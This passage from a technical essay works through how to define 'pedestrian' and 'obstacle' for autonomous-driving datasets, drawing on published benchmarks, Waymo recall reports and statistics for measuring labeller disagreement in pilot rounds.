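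The worker now doesn't count as a pedestrian until they step down from the lorry, whether or not it is moving. The falling cyclist becomes a pedestrian once clear of the bicycle. Unfortunately, the definition also excludes someone leaning against a parked car, or on the handlebars of a loaded bicycle as they push it uphill, because both are resting some weight on a vehicle. The team could say that only a person's full weight counts, but then a cyclist waiting at a traffic light with one foot on the ground would be a pedestrian. Dropping the distance also means that labellers have to mark people on balconies and café terraces, which takes time.

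What separates the waiting cyclist from the person leaning on a car is how they are positioned on the vehicle:

> **Revision 3.** A pedestrian is a person who is not inside or astride a vehicle, on a part of a vehicle meant for people, anywhere on a moving vehicle, or on an animal. Wheelchairs and pushchairs are not vehicles.

The last condition deals with farm workers in the load bed of a moving pickup, since a load bed isn't meant for people. Because a pedal is meant for people, as are a saddle and the step on a refuse lorry, a cyclist coasting on one pedal before getting off is not yet a pedestrian. This removes the conflict between the two Cityscapes rules.

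| Case | Draft | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About to step off the kerb | Undecided | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | Undecided | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Worker on the step of a stopped lorry | Undecided | Undecided | Not | Not |
| Cyclist falling off | Undecided | Undecided | Pedestrian once clear of the bicycle | Pedestrian once clear of the bicycle |
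| Person lying in the lane | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Undecided | Pedestrian | Undecided if leaning on it | Pedestrian |
| Child running, 4 m from the carriageway | Undecided | Not | Pedestrian | Pedestrian |
| Person on horseback | Not | Pedestrian | Not | Not |
| Person leaning on a parked car | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Undecided | Pedestrian |

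Revision 3 does not count a driver with the car door open and one foot on the ground as a pedestrian, because the driver is still sitting in the car. The driver therefore becomes a pedestrian only at the last moment, like the person at the kerb in the draft. Moving the boundary again would probably create problems in other cases. A "leaving vehicle" attribute for occupants warns the planning software without changing the class.

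The definition also depends heavily on "vehicle", the word whose meaning was unclear in Hart's park example. The team has to list what the word covers, such as bicycles, electric scooters and skateboards, but not walking frames.

### The parts of the full definition

One sentence can't hold all these decisions, so a usable definition has several parts, each with a reason.

| Part | Rule | Reason |
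|---|---|---|
| Core condition | Revision 3 | People who are not on a vehicle mostly move at walking pace and can turn or stop abruptly |
| Inclusions | Wheelchair users; people pushing a bicycle, with the attribute "with bicycle"; people lying down; dead bodies | Most move like people on foot; the car must not drive over a body, and can't tell whether the person is alive |
| Exclusions | Scooter and skateboard riders; mannequins and pictures of people | Riders are often faster than walkers; a mannequin or a picture is not a person |
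| Change over time | The class changes in the first frame in which the core condition becomes true or false | A late change leaves the software predicting the wrong movement |
| Groups | Each person has a separate label, including a child in someone's arms or in a pushchair | People can separate, and a pushchair can roll away |
| Default | If no rule settles the case, the labeller chooses "pedestrian", marks it "undecided" and notes what is unusual | The person stays in the data and the team can find the case again |

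The reasons help a team notice when a rule no longer fits. A powered wheelchair travelling at 12 km/h satisfies the rule for wheelchair users, but it does not move like someone on foot, which was one reason for the rule. The team can then decide whether legal priority is enough to keep it in the class or whether it needs a speed attribute.

The entry for people pushing a bicycle adopts reading A, based on the recordings and legal advice discussed earlier and not on the definition alone. If either the recordings or the advice supported a different reading, the team would have to change the rule.

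### Looking for the definition in other people's words

Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019) proposed using existing knowledge to establish what a concept includes, instead of drafting a definition. Their position paper, *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, uses the pedestrian as its example of a hard-to-specify concept. They planned to extract "a universally accepted benchmark" for the concept, then compare the dataset and the trained model with it to find what each lacks.

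Barzamini, Shahzad and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-level semantic web*, carried out a version of the plan. They ask whether a person riding, carrying or standing on a bike is a pedestrian, and observe that the answer differs from person to person. Their method has four main steps:

1. They collected words that occur near "pedestrian" in digitised books, along with related words from online word-association tools. This produced 1,207 different words.
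2. They kept the words closest in meaning to "pedestrian", judged by how words are used in Wikipedia and Google News, which left 303.
3. They searched Twitter for posts containing "pedestrian" and one of these words. From about 1.3 million posts they extracted triplets of subject, verb and object, such as "bus hit wheelchair".
4. They joined selected triplets into a network of 78 terms and 339 links.

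The network led the researchers to wheelchairs, which were missing from four of the five pedestrian and person datasets they checked. A team drafting a definition at a desk might have missed this gap. The researchers added 608 pictures of people in wheelchairs to a detector's training data and tested it on 106 others. The share of people it found in the test pictures rose from 87% to 94%, and its average precision rose from 0.249 to 0.934.

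The larger gain is hard to interpret because the scores before and after retraining don't measure quite the same task. In that experiment, the labels put one box around the person and the wheelchair together, and the retrained detector had a new class, "Person-in-wheelchair". A second experiment used separate boxes, but two rows of its results seem to be swapped, since they show a big improvement on the large mixed test set and hardly any on the wheelchair pictures. If so, the score on the wheelchair pictures rose from 0.300 to 0.898.

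None of this tests whether the concept is right. Barzamini and colleagues measured the detector's performance and compared the network's terms with existing datasets. They decided against asking people to judge the network because the answers would depend on each participant's experience and perspective. But the network itself comes from what people happened to write. Its topics include two events from the news, a collapsing bridge and an accident involving an Uber car, and its links record that words occur together. "Pedestrian" and "bicyclist" are close in meaning by this measure, but a labeller can't tell from that whether a bicyclist is a pedestrian.

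In their next paper, *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) consider the dictionary definition of a pedestrian, "person who travels by foot", too narrow because it leaves out people who are riding a bike, roller-skating or using a wheelchair. Czarnecki and Salay's definition excludes riders. Specialists therefore disagree about whether to count a person riding a bicycle, which is a more basic case than a person pushing one, so a universally accepted benchmark seems unlikely. The method works better as a supplement to the boundary-case search, because it suggests properties that the team forgot to list. Barzamini and Rahimi (2022) continued in that direction in *CADE*, working on benchmarks for what a dataset should contain.

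### Can human recognition replace the definition?

One way to avoid writing a definition might be to require the detector to recognise whatever people recognise, since people know a pedestrian when they see one. Hu, Salay, Czarnecki, Rahimi and colleagues (2020) propose a similar-sounding requirement in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. If a change to a picture doesn't alter what a person perceives, it should not alter the detector's output either, apart from expected changes such as a box moving with its object. The test is demanding enough that a well-known detector failed it, mistaking a sign for a traffic light when they added noise too faint for people to see.

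In the 2022 work, Hu and colleagues measured human tolerance with about 2,000 participants, who had to recognise cars in pictures altered in eight ways. They expressed the strength of each alteration on a scale that starts at 0, where there is no visible loss of quality, and approaches 1 as the picture loses its information. For frost, the results led to the requirement that a detector's accuracy should not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84. In general form, the requirement is

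m(f, f\*, altered pictures) ≥ m(f, f\*, original pictures)

where f is the detector, f\* gives the correct label for each picture, and m measures how well the two match. The method takes f\* as given, but f\* is exactly what the two engineers disagree about. Suppose a detector follows reading A perfectly, with and without frost. Judged by reading A, its accuracy is 100% on both sets of pictures. Judged by reading B, which differs on 3% of objects, its accuracy is 97% on both. It satisfies the requirement either way. Their other requirement, that the detector's answer should stay the same after the alteration, doesn't use f\* at all and so can't settle the matter either.

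Hu and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that there is no consensus on what a pedestrian is, and they offer human performance as a baseline for a subset of the behaviour a detector needs. Their experiments establish how far a picture can deteriorate before a person can no longer recognise what is in it. This doesn't settle whether someone with a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, because the engineers can already see that person clearly.

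Human recognition is a good enough specification for most objects, because everyone classifies them the same way. On boundary cases, people recognise what is there but name it differently. Asking experienced drivers what they would do if they encountered the person with the bicycle would be more informative than asking them for a name, because the answer relates to the class's purpose.

### If we could define it, would we need machine learning?

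Chechik (2019), in *Uncertain Requirements, Assurance and Machine Learning*, describes learning from examples as extremely useful for a concept such as the pedestrian, but says it makes the safety of the result very hard to assess. A definition may help with that assessment, but it is difficult to write. Engineers turned to machine learning for perception because nobody could write down the rules, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge this as a difficulty for their own project.

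The objection confuses a rule for finding pedestrians in pixels, which machine learning replaces, with a rule for labelling them, which a team still needs to write. Revision 3 is the second kind. It describes people and vehicles for a labeller who can already see both. It would be useless as a detector, but it lets two labellers looking at the same refuse lorry give the same answer.

The objection is partly right, because open texture means that no rule for labellers will ever cover every case. A team can still settle the boundary cases that are common or dangerous and use the default for the rest. Learning from examples still requires those decisions, because someone has to choose the examples. Barzamini and colleagues had to decide that a wheelchair user is a pedestrian before they could add 608 pictures of wheelchair users to the pedestrian data.

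## Defining an obstacle

The definition of an obstacle has to account for the vehicle, its speed and the consequences of avoiding the object, as well as the object itself. A steel bar lying across the lane is an obstacle to a small car at 100 km/h, a bump to the same car at walking pace, and hardly noticeable to a large tractor. By contrast, whether a person pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian doesn't depend on which vehicle is approaching.

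One way to write this down is to compare two harms. An object o is an obstacle to vehicle m at speed v in situation s if

harm of hitting(o, m, v) > harm of avoiding(o, m, v, s)

The left side includes harm to the object, which is nearly all of the harm if the car hits a cat. It rises steeply with speed, since a car has a hundred times as much kinetic energy at 100 km/h as at 10 km/h. The right side depends mostly on traffic. Suppose a car brakes hard from 100 km/h with another car one second behind it. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, they need 14 m more road than they have. On an empty street at 30 km/h, braking delays the car by only a few seconds.

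Nobody can calculate these harms exactly, but the inequality shows how two engineers can agree on what an object is and still disagree about whether it is an obstacle, for example because one is thinking of a delivery van in a side street and the other of a car on a motorway.

### Bags, bars and holes

A plastic bag full of air can look as big as a box, but a car can drive through it. Steam from a manhole can reflect enough laser light to resemble something solid. A low steel bar fits under the bumper but can burst a tyre. From a distance, a foam block looks like a concrete block of the same size. A thin chain across an entrance is mostly gaps. A pothole is a missing piece of road, so there is no object to find. Standing water looks flat whatever its depth. A small animal will barely scratch the car, but most people would want the car to avoid it if it safely can.

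Some cases, such as a mannequin, are hard only because of what the sensors can detect, but the team still has to decide what the car should do about an object such as a block of unknown material. Everyone may see a small animal clearly and still disagree about how hard the car should brake for it.

### Three definitions

Teams can define an obstacle in three main ways:

- **Class list:** an obstacle is any vehicle, person, animal, traffic cone, barrier or box on the road.
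- **Free space:** an obstacle is anything that occupies space above the road surface.
- **Physical test:** an obstacle is a solid object at least 10 cm high with a volume of at least one litre.

The table applies them to a car travelling at 50 km/h with another car close behind. It assumes the sensors report everything correctly, so all the errors come from the definitions. The second column is a judgement, and a team might reasonably change it for a slower vehicle.

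| Case | Suitable response | Class list | Free space | Physical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty plastic bag | Drive on | Correct | Needless braking | Correct |
| Steel bar, 8 cm high | Avoid | Missed | Correct | Missed |
| Large foam block | Drive on | Needless braking, if it counts as a box | Needless braking | Needless braking |
| Thin chain across an entrance | Stop | Undecided: a chain may or may not be a barrier | Correct | Missed |
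| Deep pothole | Avoid | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| **Total** | | 2 missed, 1 undecided, up to 1 needless | 1 missed, 2 needless | 3 missed, 1 needless |

A team can add "steel bar" and "pothole" to the class list, but each addition helps only with that kind of object, and a lorry may still drop something that isn't on the list. A list also makes it easy to leave out rare classes, as the *nuScenes* detection task does with animals and debris.

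The physical test misses the chain because four metres of 6 mm chain contain less than half a litre of steel. Lowering the limits to 5 cm and 0.3 litres would catch both the chain and the bar, but the car would then brake for a drinks can. Adding weight or stiffness to the test would distinguish the foam from the concrete, but cameras and laser scanners can't measure those properties.

Even height is hard to measure in time to stop. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs 78 m to stop. At that distance, the beams of a laser scanner with 0.1° spacing are 14 cm apart, so the scanner can't reliably tell an 8 cm bar from a 12 cm one and may miss both. The rule therefore needs a default for objects of unknown height.

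Of the definitions in the table, the free-space definition leads to the fewest dangerous errors, but it causes more braking. Extending it to places where the surface drops would cover potholes but not standing water, whose surface is level. Defining an obstacle as "anything that isn't drivable" would cover every case, but deciding what counts as "drivable" is the same problem.

A team could start from free space and list what the car may drive through or over. Mori and colleagues give a basis for this list by separating obstacles likely to cause injury from the rest. They also note that collisions with different animal species differ in severity. Hitting a cow is far more dangerous for the people in the car than hitting a duck, so "animal" is too broad a class for this purpose.

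### What the benchmarks count

Researchers test obstacle detectors on shared sets of labelled images, and the labels in each set define what counts as an obstacle. Lost and Found, an early set of German street scenes, has labels only for the road surface and nine types of object on it. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) point out in *SegmentMeIfYouCan* that the Lost and Found labels mark children and bicycles as anomalies but not other people. They removed the children, the bicycles and some invalid labels, which left 1,709 of the 1,864 labelled regions.

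Chan and colleagues' benchmark has two parts. In the first, an anomaly is anything that doesn't fit one of the 19 Cityscapes classes used for evaluation. This definition leaves conceptual uncertainty because the boundaries of those classes are fuzzy. It's unclear, for example, whether a rickshaw is an unusual car or something new. Partly for that reason, they added a second part, RoadObstacle21, in which nobody has to name the object. Labellers marked every object visually enclosed by drivable road, and the evaluation excluded everything off the road.

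This rule is easy to apply, and at least three people reviewed each image. It still leaves gaps:

- A child standing at the kerb is off the road and doesn't count.
- A chain fixed to posts on both sides of the road isn't enclosed by road, so the wording may not cover it.
- The stated task is to separate drivable from non-drivable area, but labellers marked only objects, and they treated patches of road that merely look different as drivable. A pothole could fall under either description.

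RoadObstacle21 also gives every enclosed object the same label, though the objects are of 31 types, including stuffed toys and tree stumps (*What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, 2025). Chan and colleagues describe the objects as hazardous, while the survey *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) calls them "not necessarily street hazards". The survey seems right about the toys. A detector gets full credit for finding every toy, even if the car should drive over some of them.

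The definition covers known and unknown objects, but Chan and colleagues chose only objects that are also anomalies. A method that detects unfamiliar things could therefore score well even if it cannot find a stationary car. Later work has followed the examples more than the definition. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the obstacle part as containing small, previously unseen objects such as boxes and debris. Its method is trained on Cityscapes scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs.

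One common measure is the false positive rate, the share of ordinary road pixels that a method wrongly marks as obstacles when it is set to find 95% of the obstacle pixels. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles fill 0.12% of the image area and ordinary road fills 39.08%. Even a method with a false positive rate of 1% would wrongly mark 0.39% of the image and correctly mark 0.11%, more than three wrong pixels for each correct one. The rate also doesn't measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily, because it is the same whether the wrong pixels form one distant patch or are scattered across the car's path.

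Newer benchmarks come closer to defining obstacles by how the car should respond. The COOOL benchmark, described in *2COOOL* (2025), has over 200 dashcam videos, with hazards including kangaroos, smoke and plastic bags blowing across the road. It also records how drivers reacted. If most drivers went straight through the plastic bags, that would be good evidence for a definition that lets the car do the same.

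*CoLT-Drive* (2026) sorts 50 obstacle types into five categories by the driving action they require. "Full blockage" contains a fallen tree, a flooded road and a fire engine, which have little in common except that a car can't get past them. "Road hazard" contains potholes, a cable across the lane and a steel road plate. This sorting resembles the earlier pair test, but the benchmark uses only scenes in which a human can decide the correct action, so it leaves out boundary cases where people would disagree.

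In *Fail2Drive* (2026), a simulated car has to drive through the scene, and the test designers can build an obstacle from any objects in the simulator. These obstacles block the road, so the car doesn't have to decide whether to drive over them. *DriveOSS* (2026) works with laser points, keeping the names of known classes and labelling everything unfamiliar "outlier". *DriveOSS* warns that a good score doesn't establish readiness for the road, because the dataset covers a limited range of places, sensors and objects.

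What counts as an obstacle changes again for someone on foot. *PEDESTRIAN* (2025) uses phone videos recorded on pavements, and its obstacles include benches, bins and bus stops, which are rarely in a car's path. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), another benchmark for walkers, argues that the objects in car-mounted datasets such as Waymo's suit driving rather than walking. It also reports that models on *PEDESTRIAN* reach over 99% accuracy, but notes that they only classified obstacles and did not locate them. A model can therefore identify a bench without showing whether it is in someone's way.

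### Occupancy without names

Occupancy detection divides the space around a car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether something occupies each one. Unlike a detector limited to a list of classes, it doesn't need to identify the thing, so it can detect an overturned forklift even if the training data contained no forklifts. This might seem to make a definition of "obstacle" unnecessary, since the car could avoid any occupied space.

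Someone still has to define when a voxel is "full" in the training data, and decide whether steam counts. Voxel size also implicitly affects what counts as an obstacle. If voxels are 20 cm high, an 8 cm steel bar shares the lowest one with the road surface, and that voxel has to be labelled either occupied or free. A pothole's voxels are empty, so occupancy alone doesn't mark it as an obstacle.

Deciding what the car may drive over is harder. A foam block and a concrete block of the same size fill the same voxels, so planning software that uses occupancy alone has to brake for both or for neither. If one block in ten is concrete, braking for every block is needless nine times out of ten, and braking for none means hitting the concrete one. A slow vehicle with nobody behind it can brake every time with little risk, so occupancy may well be enough for it. A car on a motorway needs some evidence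 about what the block is made of.

How hard a car should brake depends on what an object is as well as its shape. A small child and a litter bin can fill nearly the same space, but the car should leave more room for the child and brake harder to avoid them. Waymo told TechCrunch that its system is more cautious around children and pedestrians, and that its ability to distinguish types of object informs how it drives (*A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles*, 2024).

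A sequence of occupancy grids shows the speed of anything already moving, but it doesn't show that a dog sitting at the kerb may soon move, while a bollard won't.

Occupancy alone can't define an obstacle for a combine harvester, which has to drive into standing wheat almost a metre high but stop for a person or a deer lying in it. Treating all occupied space as an obstacle would keep the harvester out of the crop, but treating everything up to the height of the wheat as free space could lead it to run over the person or deer. The definition therefore has to specify what the material is. Occupancy detection is still valuable on roads, where most solid things are worth avoiding, but it only reduces the number of decisions about what counts as an obstacle.

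### Collisions on real roads

When a car hits something, the definition of an obstacle may have been wrong or the detection may have failed. An investigator can distinguish these by asking whether the car would still have hit the object if it had known the exact position and shape of everything nearby. If so, better detection alone would not have helped, and the fault lies in the definition, the planning rules that depend on it, or the distance available for stopping.

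The clearest example is a wooden utility pole that an empty Waymo car hit in a Phoenix alley in May 2024, while pulling over at low speed. Waymo described the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a form that manufacturers submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. A collision could occur if four things were true at once:

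1. The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
2. The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else nearby that the car would have avoided.

The system must have detected the pole to give it a score. The score's name suggests that it estimates the harm of hitting something, much like the left side of the inequality above, and the estimate for a utility pole was too low. Waymo doesn't state whether the scoring rule was wrong or the software misapplied a sensible rule. Only a wrong rule would be a failure of definition. The company responded with a map update and new software that handles poles and "pole-like permanent objects" better, so it dealt with a gap in a general score partly by singling out a kind of object.

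Waymo had a similar problem with a flooded road. In April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop in this situation. The system had a category for possibly impassable water, but the category didn't lead to a strong enough response. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could operate, which avoids having to decide how deep water must be to count as an obstacle.

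The evidence on gates and chains is less clear. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven Waymo collisions since December 2022, and Waymo later reported nine more. None of the 16 caused injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or how it responded to the detection. Sensors could miss a thin chain, or software could detect it and treat it as harmless. Waymo's wording could describe either failure, so the collisions don't prove that the definition was bad. Waymo says that new software, which reached the whole fleet by late December 2024, significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions, but it gives no rate.

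Waymo's explanation of a later recall has the same ambiguity. Its cars could drive at speed into motorway construction zones because they prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Better recognition would solve only the second problem, because the first requires a decision about which hazard matters more.

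In December 2024, a Waymo car turning right in Los Angeles hit a delivery robot on a crosswalk. A Waymo spokesperson told TechCrunch that the system had correctly identified the robot as an inanimate object, and that the car braked hard before hitting it at 4 mph. The robot was crossing against a red signal, stopped partway, and started again as the car turned, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA, which appears on an independent tracking site as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025). The accounts differ on whether the collision damaged the car and the robot, but neither suggests that the car failed to detect the robot.

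The label "inanimate" was correct but not very useful, because it covers both a cardboard box and a machine that can drive off. If the planning software assumed that inanimate objects would stay put, the definition was at fault, and an attribute such as "can move by itself" would help. Waymo hasn't said that the software made this assumption, and the robot may have moved too late for any car to stop.

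Most collisions with animals seem to have causes other than how "obstacle" was defined. KitKat, a well-known San Francisco shop cat, died under a Waymo car in October 2025. The company said he had darted under the car as it was pulling away. Video obtained by Mission Local (2025), a local news site, shows that he had been under it for about 25 seconds, while a woman crouched by the front tyre trying to coax him out. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said that automated cars lack object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when they're out of sight. If that explains the collision, a better definition of "obstacle" wouldn't have saved the cat, because the car no longer had any record of him. One death is also too little evidence to compare Waymo with human drivers. In The New York Times' *Waymo Was on a Roll in San Francisco* (2025), a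 city official estimates that cars kill hundreds of animals in the city each year.

In other cases, the car detected the animal and responded but couldn't stop in time. In June 2026, a dog ran out between parked cars in San Francisco. According to Waymo's report, on Platform Aeronaut, the car slowed and steered left before they made contact. In 2023, according to CarExpert, a Waymo test car detected a small dog that its human supervisor hadn't seen, but still killed it. Under the earlier assumptions, a car travelling at 20 mph needs about 11 m to stop, so no definition of an obstacle would let it stop in time for an animal that appears 8 m ahead.

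Some reports don't contain enough information to classify them. In November 2025, a Waymo car hit a domestic animal in its lane at 20 mph, and the company's account of the collision on Platform Aeronaut doesn't mention braking. The car may have failed to detect the animal, had no time to react, or detected something and judged it too small to brake for. Price (2026) reports in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash* that Musk promised better night-time detection for Tesla's robotaxis in October 2026. Better detection would help in the first case and perhaps the second, but not the third.

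The same doubt applies in Austin, Texas, where a resident said he saw a test car run over a duck without slowing down. The car belonged to Avride, another developer of automated vehicles. FOX 7 Austin's *Mueller residents upset after self-driving car runs over, kills duck* quotes the company as saying that its cars detect and respond to "road conditions, road users, and obstacles", which leaves unclear whether a duck counts as an obstacle. According to The Machine Record's *Mueller resident says an Avride self-driving car ran over*, a safety operator was at the wheel, and Avride has since replayed the scene in simulation. Those replays could show whether the car's records contain a duck-sized object in the right place, which would mean the software detected the duck but didn't treat it as worth stopping for, or an empty road, which would mean it failed to detect the duck.

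## Measuring disagreement in a pilot labelling round

People who have just written a definition cannot easily test it, because they already know what they meant. To find out how others will interpret it, a team can ask several labellers to apply it to a few hundred cases before the main recording begins. If five labellers each label 400 cases at half a minute per label, this takes about 17 hours of work in total, whereas labelling and checking the InfraParis pictures took roughly 13,400 hours.

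### Cases and labellers

The team doesn't need its own recordings for the pilot round. Public footage has realistic lighting and clutter but few boundary cases. The team can stage the rarer ones by photographing colleagues with a bicycle or a pushchair, and note facts the camera may miss, such as whether a cyclist's foot was touching the ground. A simulator can show the same scene from 10 m and from 60 m. Written descriptions, such as "a person is walking beside a bicycle with both hands on the handlebars", rule out poor visibility as the reason two labellers choose different classes.

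Boundary cases should make up a far larger share of the pilot than of real traffic. If 3% of objects are disputed, a random sample of 400 would contain about 12 disputed objects. A team might instead use 100 boundary cases, with five examples of each of 20 kinds taken from the property search and from conflicts between published datasets. The other 300 would be clear cases, which help the team estimate how often its labellers make careless mistakes.

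Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) describe such a pilot in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*. To check six driving datasets for bias, they needed labels for attributes such as age and means of transport. Five labellers and a coordinator worked through 15 pictures from each dataset on one projected screen. The labellers wrote down their answers for each picture on paper before comparing and discussing them. They disagreed a good deal at first, then less and less, and the group's decisions went into the written guidelines.

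Writing the answers down before discussing them is worth copying, because it keeps them independent of the discussion. Selecting the pictures at random is less well suited to finding conceptual gaps. Wheelchair users turned out to be less than 1% of the people in these datasets, so the labellers may never have discussed one.

A pilot with two labellers can easily miss a gap. If each person in the earlier 70/30 pool sticks to one reading, the probability that k labellers all follow the same one is 0.7ᵏ + 0.3ᵏ, which is 58% for two labellers, 17% for five and 3% for ten. Showing the same two people more pictures of pushed bicycles doesn't help, because they would give the same answers again. Detecting rarer readings takes more labellers. If only one person in ten holds a reading, there is a 35% chance that none of ten labellers will hold it.

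Some cases should appear twice, far enough apart that labellers don't remember their first answer. Labellers should also give a short reason whenever they hesitate. A reason such as "he's not riding it" shows which part of the definition the labeller relied on. Separate buttons for "can't see" and "can't decide" also help, since a single "unknown" button would mix situation uncertainty with conceptual uncertainty.

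### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the proportion of cases to which two labellers give the same label. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two people each wrote "pedestrian" for a random half of the cases and "cyclist" for the rest, they would agree on about half of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller used each label as often as they actually did, but assigned the labels at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

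Suppose two labellers in the 400-case pilot each use "pedestrian" and "cyclist" equally often, in both the clear cases and the boundary cases. Then Pₑ = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. They agree on 294 clear cases and 60 boundary cases.

| Cases | Number | Same label | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 300 | 294 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Boundary | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All | 400 | 354 | 0.885 | 0.77 |

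On the boundary cases, the labellers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, but a team that calculated only the overall kappa would probably be satisfied. A common rule of thumb calls a kappa above 0.75 excellent and one below 0.40 poor, although Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that these limits are arbitrary. With 100 cases, the 95% interval for the boundary-case kappa runs from about 0.01 to 0.39, and it should be wider because five pictures of the same kind of case are not independent tests.

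The problem would be even harder to see in ordinary footage. If 3% of the objects were boundary cases and the labellers behaved as before, they would agree on 96.9% of all objects, with a kappa of 0.94. They would disagree on about 1.9% of objects because of slips and other trouble with clear cases, and on 1.2% because of boundary cases. Someone reading a random sample of these disagreements would mostly find mistakes, and might conclude that the labellers needed to be more careful.

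Kappa can also be low when labellers agree most of the time. Fernández Llorca and colleagues had all five labellers label the same set of more than 5,000 people, and used Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two labellers. Agreement was almost the same for age (94.7%) and means of transport (95.0%), but kappa was 0.42 for age and 0.84 for means of transport. Over 90% of the people were adults, so labellers who chose ages at random, in the same proportions as the data, would have agreed 90.9% of the time, compared with 68.8% for means of transport.

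Kappa for age was low, but the set contained too few children to show whether the labellers knew what a child was. The age limit for a child also varied, from about 12 years in the guidelines to 14 in the discussion of the results. A team should therefore report agreement and kappa together for each kind of boundary case, and include enough cases on both sides of the boundary.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows any number of labellers and missing labels, so it is useful when different labellers have labelled different cases. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others, for example when labellers estimate a distance. None of these statistics identifies the cause of a disagreement.

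### Finding the cause

The two labellers disagreed on 6 clear cases and 40 boundary cases. To find out why, the team can change one thing at a time and see which disagreements disappear. First, the labellers label the cases again without seeing their earlier answers. For the disagreements that remain, the team gives them a fuller view of the scene, and finally a written rule. The figures below are invented.

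| Disagreements | Clear cases | Boundary cases | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone after relabelling | 5 | 3 | Slip |
| Gone with a fuller view | 1 | 8 | Situation uncertainty |
| Gone after a written rule | 0 | 22 | Conceptual uncertainty |
| Still there | 0 | 7 | Unclear rule, or another cause |
| **Total** | 6 | 40 | |

Relabelling identifies slips only if a labeller's idea of the class stays the same. *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues, 2014) calls changes in a person's idea of a class "concept evolution" and argues that they make labels inconsistent. *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) reports a test in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. Six of the nine changed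 labels significantly more often in one direction than in the other. Slips would have gone both ways about equally, so these six had probably changed their minds about what belonged in the class.

Guessing can look like slipping too. If two labellers have no settled view of a kind of case and guess, about half of their disagreements will disappear when they label the same cases again. The team can use the clear cases to check for guessing. The labellers disagreed on 2% of those, so slips should account for about two disagreements among 100 boundary cases. Three disagreements disappeared, which is close to that, but if 15 had disappeared, the team would have needed to ask the labellers for their reasons.

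**A fuller view** should show the same moment, from another camera or closer up. If the team plays the next two seconds of video and the person gets on the bicycle, labellers may choose "cyclist" because of what happened later. They would then agree, but the team still wouldn't know what to call the person before they got on.

A written rule can make labellers agree even if it is a bad rule. If a disagreement disappears once the rule is added, the labellers had been missing an instruction, but the team still has to judge whether that instruction is a good one. The team should also test the rule on new cases and with labellers who took no part in the discussion.

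A rule may settle what a concept means but leave labellers unsure whether an image fits it. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. Under this rule, a cyclist waiting at a traffic light is a pedestrian, but not under Cityscapes or Revision 3. The paper's examples include pictures in which nobody can tell whether a foot is touching the ground. Schwirten and colleagues also warn that labellers can't remember every rule in a long guideline, so its length causes errors. A pilot helps keep the guideline short, because the team can write rules only for the cases that people disagree about.

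These steps are needed because the votes alone don't reliably show the cause of a disagreement. Fernández Llorca and colleagues attribute most four-to-one splits to plain errors, and most closer splits to unclear limits between categories. In one convincing example, a picture showed a pedestrian and a cyclist close together, and one labeller swapped their labels. But a minority reading can also produce a four-to-one split. With five labellers from the 70/30 pool, 39% of the disputed objects would get a four-to-one split, 44% a three-to-two split, and 17% the same label from everyone. A team that treated every lone vote as an error would discard much of its evidence of a second reading.

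Combining the votes into one score loses information as well. Schwirten and colleagues start from the question of whether an object is a human being, to which labellers can answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell". They calculate ambiguity as

α = 1 − 2γ · |yes / (yes + no) − ½|

where γ is the share of labellers who gave a definite answer. (If nobody did, α is 1.) If seven of ten labellers answer "yes" and three "no", α is 0.6. If four answer "yes" and six "can't tell", α is also 0.6. The second object probably needs a better picture, while the first may need a better definition.

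In about three quarters of the cases where the five labellers in the European study disagreed about someone's means of transport, at least one had chosen "unknown". That points more to poor visibility than to rival definitions, although a labeller who couldn't decide between two classes would also have chosen "unknown".

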